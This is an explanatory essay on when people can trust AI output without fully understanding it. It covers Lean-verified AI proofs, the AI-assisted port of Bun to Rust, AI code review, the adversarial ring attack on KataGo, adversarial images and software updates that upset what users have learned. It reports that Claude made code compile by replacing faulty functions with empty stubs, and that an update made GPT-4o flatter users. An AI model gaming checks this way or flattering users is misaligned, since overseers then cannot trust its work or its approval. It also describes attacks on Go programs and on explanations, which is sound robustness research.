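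About 42% of the main results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more Lean proofs as it obtains them. Readers have only the text for the other results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the company calls the manuscripts raw research data and concedes that results without a formal proof may contain faults.

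OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

### How a proof checker works

At the core of Lean is a small program, the kernel. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or results it has already accepted. Here is a complete example:

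```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state that if *a* is twice *m* and *b* is twice *n*, then *a* + *b* is twice *m* + *n*. In other words, the sum of two even numbers is even. The last line proves this by replacing *a* with 2 × *m* and *b* with 2 × *n*, then using a library result, `Nat.mul_add`, to multiply out 2 × (*m* + *n*). Both sides of the equation are now 2 × *m* + 2 × *n*, so Lean accepts the proof. If someone added 1 to the right-hand side of the original equation, the sides would no longer match and Lean would reject the same proof.

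The proof is just as good no matter who or what wrote that line. Even if a language model found it in a way nobody can reconstruct, readers don't have to wonder whether the model's written reasoning was faithful.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose the author had added the condition *a* = 2 × *k* + 1 to a statement that already requires *a* to be even. No number is both even and odd, so Lean would accept a proof that *a* + *b* is 7, or of any other claim. Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. For example, dividing by zero gives zero in Lean, so a formal statement may cover cases that a mathematician would have excluded.

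Readers also need to know what the proof assumes. An author can add an axiom, or skip a step by writing `sorry`, which Lean allows with a warning. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, Quartz (2026) reported that the formal proofs contained no `sorry`. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on.

The kernel could have a bug, so cautious users run a proof through checkers that other people wrote. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which expressions computers can evaluate efficiently. The proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), although no one had yet documented a full review by human mathematicians.

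### Accepting a proof without understanding it

The part a person must read can be far shorter than the proof. One of the October papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues think there is little room to rig it. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. But as of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements across the release matched the original problems.

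A correct formal proof can also come with the wrong explanation. In September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check did not depend on the paper, but anyone who read the paper to learn why the checked proof works would have studied a different argument.

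Experts went furthest in accepting work they didn't fully understand in the case of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory rests on sound mathematics. Five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the formal proof, about a million lines of code, addressed the right problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

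Mathematicians have been less willing to trust papers they have to judge by reading. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs that Lean has not checked to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

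A formal proof also doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland, who would treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. How the model produced the proofs matters for predicting what it will be able to do next, but not for knowing whether a theorem is true.

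### A million lines in eleven days

Programs rarely come with a specification as exact as the statement of a theorem. A port, which rewrites a program in another language without changing what it does, has one almost as exact, because the old version shows how the new one should behave.

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the language Zig to Rust with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he is not a neutral source.

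The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece, one copy wrote the code, and at least two others saw only the changes and were told to find faults in them. The final version added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in the eleven days, Sumner would have had to read about 190 lines a minute for eight hours a day. He read much of the code side by side with the original, and otherwise watched whether the AI reviewers caught discrepancies. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

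The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which could run on either version because it is written in a third language. On one Linux system, the suite made nearly 1.4 million comparisons in 60,624 tests. Sumner adopted the new version after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

He had reason to confirm it. Earlier, he had asked for code that would compile, and Claude had removed the errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so the code compiled but did not do what it was meant to do.

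Rust's compiler also checked the new code. It rejects several kinds of memory error that had occasionally crashed Bun, except in passages that programmers mark as unsafe, which make up about 4% of the code.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of the Zig version added a file to a list while checking a condition. Claude translated it with a Rust command that the compiler leaves out of the released program, so the file reached the list only in the version that developers use for debugging.

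In another case, Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test used a project that large.

The tests showed that the new version gave the expected results in the cases someone had thought to write down. The Lean proof above covers every pair of even numbers, whereas a test of the same claim would try 4 + 6 and perhaps a few hundred other sums. To cover more cases, Bun's developers now run a program that constantly generates new inputs for the parts of Bun that read files and code. It has made 100 billion attempts and led to about 15 fixes.

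The port has also been in real use since June, when Anthropic began shipping it inside its programming tool Claude Code. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. But the count of 19 faults comes from the person in charge of the port, and it includes only those noticed within two months.

### Review at a firm with 802 developers

Most new code has no older version to match, so companies have long relied on a second person to read each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to this practice at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it adopted.

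The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each person's output before and after they started. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

| | Start of comparison | End of comparison |
|---|---|---|
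| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The output figure roughly doubled, but He and colleagues attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to AI in their main estimate, because other things at the company also changed. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

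He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share of pull requests that the company did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. They point out that the merge rate is a poor guide to quality once review becomes lenient or automated. The revert rate, the share of changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower harm. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change, and code that becomes harder to maintain may never prompt a revert.

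Evidence is mixed on how closely people review AI-written code in open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes by people working with AI received no explicit review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AI-written changes had a human review rate typically 8.1 percentage points lower than other changes, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Reviewers can also spend more effort on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewing AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds than reviewing human-written code.

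### When checking is enough

Checking can replace an explanation if someone has stated exactly what the result must do, the checker is reliable, and the check covers every case that matters. A formal proof meets these conditions once people have vouched for its statement and axioms. Like Thompson's chess table, it covers every case, so trusting it doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones, as trusting a track record does.

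Formal proofs therefore count against the strong reading of the claim, which requires people to understand how the machine arrived at its answer. People must still understand the statement being proved, but this doesn't support the strong reading, because the statement only describes the problem.

However, checking one result gives people little reason to trust others. A mathematician who accepts the zeta result still knows little about which of the same model's unchecked papers are wrong. Knowing the cause of an error can help people find similar ones. Once Sumner had worked out that some lines look alike in Zig and Rust but behave differently, engineers could search for more such lines, which they would not have known to do from a list of passed tests.

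Checking fails when nobody has written down the goal. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to make an online checkout faster, and the agent removes the page where customers confirm their address. The checkout is faster and every test passes, because nobody thought to test for a page that had always been there. More parcels then go to old addresses. The company can add a test afterwards, but it can't write tests for harms nobody has imagined. A reviewer who reads the change and knows what the page was for could catch the mistake before it affected any customers.

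### Understanding as part of the goal

Some mathematicians object that they want more than a correct answer. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports the view that working through hard problems produces new techniques, connections between fields and further questions. On this view, a million lines of verified code can settle a problem without giving mathematicians much of what they hoped to gain from solving it. OpenAI seems to partly agree, since it has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results that AI produces.

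But understanding can come later. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves long after it had chosen them, and mathematicians can study a theorem more confidently once they know it is true. Leech and colleagues already list a follow-up to the zeta result. How much people learn will depend partly on whether they can read the proofs, so good writing matters even for results that Lean has checked.

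People usually need some understanding of software because they will have to change it again. Sumner planned for this by having Claude follow the structure of the Zig code closely, even where a Rust programmer would have written something different, so that engineers who knew the old version could find their way around the new one. He left rewriting the code in a more natural Rust style for later.

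## A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Bun had passed a fixed set of tests, but KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, seemed to have a much broader record. Enthusiasts and professionals have played against it and used it to analyse their games since 2019, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) described an opponent that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though a beginner could beat that opponent. As far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

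### Stones, groups and rings

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to the group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both with one move. Most groups look like lines or branching trees, but occasionally a group loops around some enemy stones and joins itself to form a ring, which can be captured under the same rules.

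### An opponent that beginners can beat

KataGo learned Go by playing itself, much as AlphaZero learned chess, and it also combines a neural network with a search. Wang and colleagues trained their opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. During training, they could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The opponent learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

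The opponent's first trick relied on the scoring rules. When KataGo played without search and was far ahead, it would pass even though a few of the opponent's doomed stones were still inside its territory. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game, and under the rules for computer Go the territory around those stones did not count. The researchers considered this weakness too simple, so they prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a new opponent.

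The new opponent won by capturing rings, and it also beat KataGo without the change. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, and the opponent used 600.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

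With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, which is too slow for a normal game.

The opponent plays badly. An author who was new to Go beat it, and it ranked as a novice on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games. The sample games on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, show how much it depends on its trap. In ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it won eight, mostly by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

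Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He built a small group, lured the program into surrounding it, and then slowly surrounded the program's ring of stones. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose.

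### What KataGo misjudged

In one game that Pelrine analysed, the opponent began to encircle KataGo's ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with an easy move that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring. In games like this, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and sometimes the estimate dropped only one move before the capture.

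Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions to find out whether the ring itself was the cause. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The researchers also found a few parts of the network whose activity changed across the whole board when the ring was broken, though these changes may only reflect an error made earlier in the network.

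KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, a method that adds up liberties by passing a count from stone to stone would work on a branching group but might count the same liberties more than once on a ring. Nobody has established exactly what the network calculates.

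This case is a problem for anyone who relies on a machine's stated confidence. The network's probabilities helped people decide which answers to check on the visual puzzles, but a player looking at KataGo's probabilities would have seen no reason to check anything. Consulting another program might not have helped either, since people have used the same attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

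### Three defences

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

1. **Training on chosen positions.** A small share of KataGo's practice games started from positions in which a ring attack was under way.
2. **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against the opponent, trained the opponent to beat the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
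3. **A different network.** KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained opponents specifically against each defended program.

| Defence | Result against earlier opponents | Win rate of a newly trained opponent (program using 65,536 visits) |
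|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions | No losses to the original opponent | 56% |
| Repeated attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage of games | 42% |
| Different network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original opponent, using 512 visits | 78% |

The first two defences made KataGo harder to beat than the undefended version, which had lost 82% of its games even with a million visits, but neither came close to making it safe. The vision transformer had no special training against rings, so its result mainly shows that the original type of network was not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely see a ring attack, and so never learn to judge one.

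The new attacks were mostly variations on the old one, with a larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. A person who understands the idea can defend against them all about equally well. KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, KataGo's developer agreed that two of the later attacks were still ring attacks.

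One new attack worked differently, leading KataGo to give away two stones in a position where capturing one back would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

None of this proves that the problem is unsolvable. Defending against a known attack took little computing. In the repeated training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much, so faster ways of finding them could make the defence much stronger. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in another two-player setting, such methods made programs harder to exploit than ordinary training did. However, an opponent trained against each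 program still learned to win more than half the time.

### The world's best player and KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he started each game with a two-stone handicap and was still not confident that he could win consistently. Shin lost the first game after KataGo's unusual second move made a month of preparation useless, Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his handicap lead, so the match gives little evidence about whether KataGo can still be trapped with rings. It does show how strong KataGo is against good play, since the best player in the world needed two extra stones to compete with it. Pelrine, by contrast, had given a KataGo-based program nine stones and won.

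A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go. As 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports, he described playing chaotic moves that gradually wear the program down, and said this could work even after giving it nine stones. His description resembles Pelrine's results, but it was a livestream remark, not a test of current programs.

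### Average and worst-case reliability

A program can almost never fail in ordinary use and still fail almost every time someone wants it to. Suppose that a dangerous situation comes up in a share *s* of games, that the program loses a share *b* of those games, and that it loses a share *g* of all others. Its overall failure rate is:

*sb* + (1 − *s*)*g*

If rings come up in one ordinary game in 10,000, and the program loses 97% of those games but only one in 1,000 of the others, it loses about 0.11% of its games overall. An opponent who can create a ring in 99% of games raises the program's loss rate to 96%. The program is the same in both cases, and the only change is in *s*, the share of games with a ring, which the opponent controls.

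Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. With these invented figures, a tester who plays 1,000 ordinary games has a 90% chance of never seeing a ring. The tester would need to play about 30,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By then the program would have lost about 30 games for other reasons, so one more loss would hardly stand out.

A user's mental model has the same gap if it comes from ordinary games. Someone who has watched KataGo win for years has good reason to expect it to win the next ordinary game, but no reason to expect it to beat a stranger who has studied it for weaknesses. Calibrated trust therefore depends on who chooses the situations as well as on the task. A club player can reasonably use KataGo to review a game against a friend, but a tournament organiser who offers a prize for beating it should expect someone to win it. Zacharias and colleagues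 open their chapter on trust with a picture that contrasts a benign commercial environment with an adversarial military one.

Afroogh and colleagues recommend certifying the average performance of AI systems. Such a certificate would have been accurate for KataGo's usual opponents but badly misleading about the new one. To be useful in a hostile setting, a certificate must also include what happened when capable people tried to make the system fail, how much they knew about it and how long they tried. Even a good result shows only that those people did not succeed. KataGo's defended versions withstood the old attacks but lost to a newly trained one.

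Nothing in KataGo's record suggested that rings were different from the positions it usually handled well, and defenders of explainability can find support in that. But adversarial testing found the weakness, and the study of the network's internal activity came afterwards. Users also don't need to know the cause to protect themselves. A beginner who has heard that KataGo misjudges rings can look for one on the board and overrule the program, even though it would beat any professional.

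### Would a more human-like machine do better?

People easily notice a threatened ring, so a program that judged groups as people do would presumably avoid this trap. People might also find its remaining mistakes easier to anticipate, a benefit Zacharias and colleagues hoped cognitive congruence would bring. Researchers have studied this idea more directly in image recognition, where a similar weakness has been known for longer.

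An *adversarial image* is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose that a classifier adds them up, counting each equally for or against a label. If an attacker shifts every number slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label, the total effect is about 150,000 times that of a single shift. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so their total effect is typically only about 390 times that of a single shift. The attacker's noise therefore has nearly 400 times the effect of random noise, although both look equally faint. Real classifiers are more complicated, but the example shows why a system can cope well with random noise and still fail on noise that someone has designed.

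Wang and colleagues note that training on adversarial images helps somewhat but takes a lot of computation. Another approach is to make a model's internal picture of the world more like a person's. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) starts from the observation that people organise things at several levels. They see a poodle as different from a terrier, but both as dogs, and dogs as more like cats than like lorries. Image models capture some of these levels poorly.

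The researchers first trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's judgements of which images are alike, such as which is the odd one out of three. They then used the teacher's judgements to adjust other, already trained image models. The adjusted models matched human similarity judgements more closely, including how uncertain people were. They also did better on several standard tasks and on images unlike those they had been trained on.

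This is encouraging evidence that human-like representations can make a model more robust. But a model that copes with unfamiliar images may still fail on images designed to fool that particular model. KataGo handled many unfamiliar positions well and still lost to an opponent trained against it. Similarity judgements are also only one aspect of how people see. Two models could agree that a dog is more like a cat than a lorry, yet rely on different details to recognise the dog.

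People are not a perfect standard either. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), whom Tseng and colleagues cite, found that subtle adversarial changes to images can influence human perception as well as machines. A machine that saw exactly as people do would be subject to the same illusions, much as Maia reproduces chess players' blunders.

### When someone tampers with the explanation

Attackers can go beyond games and pictures by hiding misleading instructions in the web pages, emails or documents that an AI agent reads. They may also be able to change the agent's explanation, so a user can't rely on it to reveal that something has gone wrong.

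Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, made hardly visible changes to images. The classifier's output stayed almost the same, but the heat map meant to explain it changed into a pattern the researchers had chosen. They also proposed ways to make heat maps harder to manipulate.

Doctors could have noticed from the heat map that the biased pneumonia model was using bones to make its diagnosis. Someone who wanted to hide such a fault could try to alter the X-ray file so that the map highlighted the lungs instead, which would give doctors who had learned to check the map another reason to trust the wrong diagnosis.

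## Software updates that upset what users have learned

What players learn about KataGo's blind spot applies only to certain versions of the program. If a version has been trained on ring positions, players who overrule it whenever they see a ring may reject good moves. Any machine that changes after people have learned when to trust it can cause this problem.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues ran the standard experiment on this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and also described it in a workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts which discharged patients will soon return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly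 patients. The new version makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but they occur where she has learned not to look for them.

### An update halfway through a game

In the experiment, paid online workers judged whether each of 150 box-like objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its answers would earn nothing on average.

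The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the task without help. But Marvin's errors followed a rule based on visible features. For example, it might be wrong about blue squares. Workers saw the result after each object, so they could gradually work out the rule.

After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the rule for its errors stayed the same. For a second group, Marvin made errors on only some of the objects it had previously got wrong, such as small blue squares. For a third, its errors followed a new rule that covered objects it had previously got right.

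Bansal and colleagues found that the second kind of update raised workers' scores. The third kind lowered them below the scores with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Scores fell after the change and levelled off again once workers learned the new rule. The workshop paper shows the scores as curves and does not state how many workers took part, so it is hard to judge how large or certain the difference was.

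The payments made the update likely to do harm. Over the remaining 75 objects, it gave workers about four more right answers, worth at most 15 cents in total, while a single wrongly accepted answer cost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose these amounts to imitate high-stakes work. The same update might have helped in a task where mistakes cost less.

Marvin never explained an answer. The workers learned when to overrule it from feedback alone, and this worked until the update.

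### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a *compatibility score*, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

Suppose that version 1 is right on 80 of 100 cases and version 2 on 88, but that version 2 gets 8 of the original 80 wrong. The compatibility score is 72/80, or 90%. Version 2 fixes 16 old errors and adds 8 new ones, so two-thirds of its 12 errors are on cases where users had learned to trust the system.

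At the experiment's rates of pay, a user who had learned version 1's errors perfectly would earn these amounts:

| | Version 1 | Version 2, old habits | Version 2, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $1.60 | $3.52 |

Someone who accepted all of version 2's answers without thinking would also earn $1.60, so in this example, out-of-date knowledge of the machine is no more useful than having no knowledge of it.

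A score of 90% is only slightly higher than chance would produce at the new version's accuracy. If version 2's 12 errors had fallen at random, they would have hit about 12% of the cases version 1 got right, for a score of about 88%. The update in the example therefore did hardly anything to protect what users had learned.

The score also counts every old success equally, whether or not anyone relied on it. Bansal and colleagues define a second kind of compatibility that counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the machine. A doctor who always checks the system's predictions for young patients is not misled by new errors in them. But a developer with thousands of users can't track what each has learned, so the general score is more practical.

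The researchers tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved overall performance every time, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Two hundred examples is a very small training set, so a commercial product with a better first version would probably have fewer correct predictions become wrong after an update.

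### What compatibility costs

Ordinary training minimises a loss *L*, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. It takes no account of earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + *λD*

*D* equals *L* on examples that the old version got right and zero on all others. The examples it got right therefore count 1 + *λ* times as much as the others, and a developer chooses *λ* according to how much compatibility matters.

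Suppose a change to the model would fix 10 old errors but cause 8 new ones in cases it used to get right, counting errors instead of probabilities. Ordinary training would accept the change because it leaves two fewer errors. With *λ* at 0.5, the 8 new errors count as 12, more than the 10 fixed errors, so training would reject it. Users would avoid 8 surprises, but the model would make two more errors than with the change.

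In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility reduced performance considerably. The researchers also tried training the new model to copy the old one's probabilities, which encourages it to copy the old one's mistakes too. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users to improve the trade-off, but the gains varied widely between users.

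The penalty is most useful when people relearn slowly. The lost accuracy lasts as long as the new version is in use, whereas users are misled only until they have learned the new version's errors. Marvin's partners got a result after every object, but the doctor has to wait weeks to find out whether a patient returns to hospital, so she would go on trusting the wrong predictions for much longer.

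### GPT-4o in April and August 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

A compatibility score based on exam questions could have missed this change, because the model's factual answers might have been as accurate as before. The update changed how much users could learn from the model's approval. Suppose a model approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, so that it is three times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one. If an update raises the approval rate for bad plans to 80%, its approval becomes almost worthless as a sign of quality, but someone used to the old version will still take it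 as encouragement.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

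By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week, people had used the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions and the old model again, all under the same name. The company had not announced the original update because it expected the change to be subtle.

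In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, then brought GPT-4o back as an option within days after protests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some people had learned the model's quirks and built their working methods around them. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

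*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost companion rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Lai's figures support this for many posts, but grief does not explain the complaints about work. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who valued GPT-4o's criticism of fiction and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story.

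Such complaints can't show whether GPT-5 was worse at these tasks. People who have spent a year adapting their prompts to one model may get poorer answers from a better one until they adapt again. The posts Lai studied also came from only 381 accounts over nine days, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Developers can avoid some surprises by using a *snapshot*, a dated version that stays fixed. But the latest GPT-4o snapshot is from November 2024, so it does not preserve the later version many ChatGPT users were used to.

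### How many right answers an update loses

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted the questions that an old version of a language model answered correctly and a newer one got wrong. Their measure is one minus the compatibility score. They compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

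Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, depending on the versions compared. But on HumanEval, a programming test, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old one had solved. Each update therefore lost at least 8% of the old successes, and possibly far more.

In one of the researchers' examples, Judy teaches five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. The old version of Qwen correctly calculated that she earns $7,425 a week. The new version answered $2,925, which is what she would earn if she taught only five classes in total from Monday to Friday. A user who had watched the old version solve such problems would have had no reason to check the new answer.

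Users who expect an update to break mainly the answers that the old version was unsure about may be right on some tasks but not on others. On one multiple-choice test, the old version had been less confident about a randomly chosen broken answer than about a randomly chosen kept one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval, the figure was between 44% and 64%, not much better than chance. Sheng and Lu found no signal that worked best for every task and update.

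They also tried sending the 10% of questions that seemed riskiest back to the old version. This recovers some correct answers that the update lost, but gives up some of the new version's improvements. Only one of the three cases they highlight produced a clear net gain, which was 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval, or about three problems.

Going back to the old version can be worse than updating. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a search result is relevant. With one prompt, updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A different prompt led to much higher losses for nearly all the model families, so the disruption depends partly on how people use the model.

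These are small models by current standards, and Sheng and Lu chose open ones because they needed access to the models' internal activity. They also recorded one answer per question. A slight rewording of the question might have changed some of the lost answers even without an update.

### Changes without a new release

Trust can also go out of date when nobody has released a new version.

| Kind of change | Example | What could alert the user |
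|---|---|---|
| Planned update | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 | Release notes and comparisons with the old version |
| Learning during use | A robot adjusts to its user's corrections | A comparison of its behaviour before and after |
| Changed environment | A hospital buys a new scanner, but its diagnostic model stays the same | Monitoring of new cases and results |

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied learning during use. In the experiment, 280 people watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its moves over five rounds. After each round, the system chose whichever pre-trained agent best matched the corrections so far. This is simpler than real learning, but the user still has to decide whether the corrections helped.

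In the group that received every update automatically, about a third of the updates failed to improve the agent's average performance across 18 boards. The other participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group compared the agents on the board where the participants had just made corrections, and another on a board where the two agents' scores differed most.

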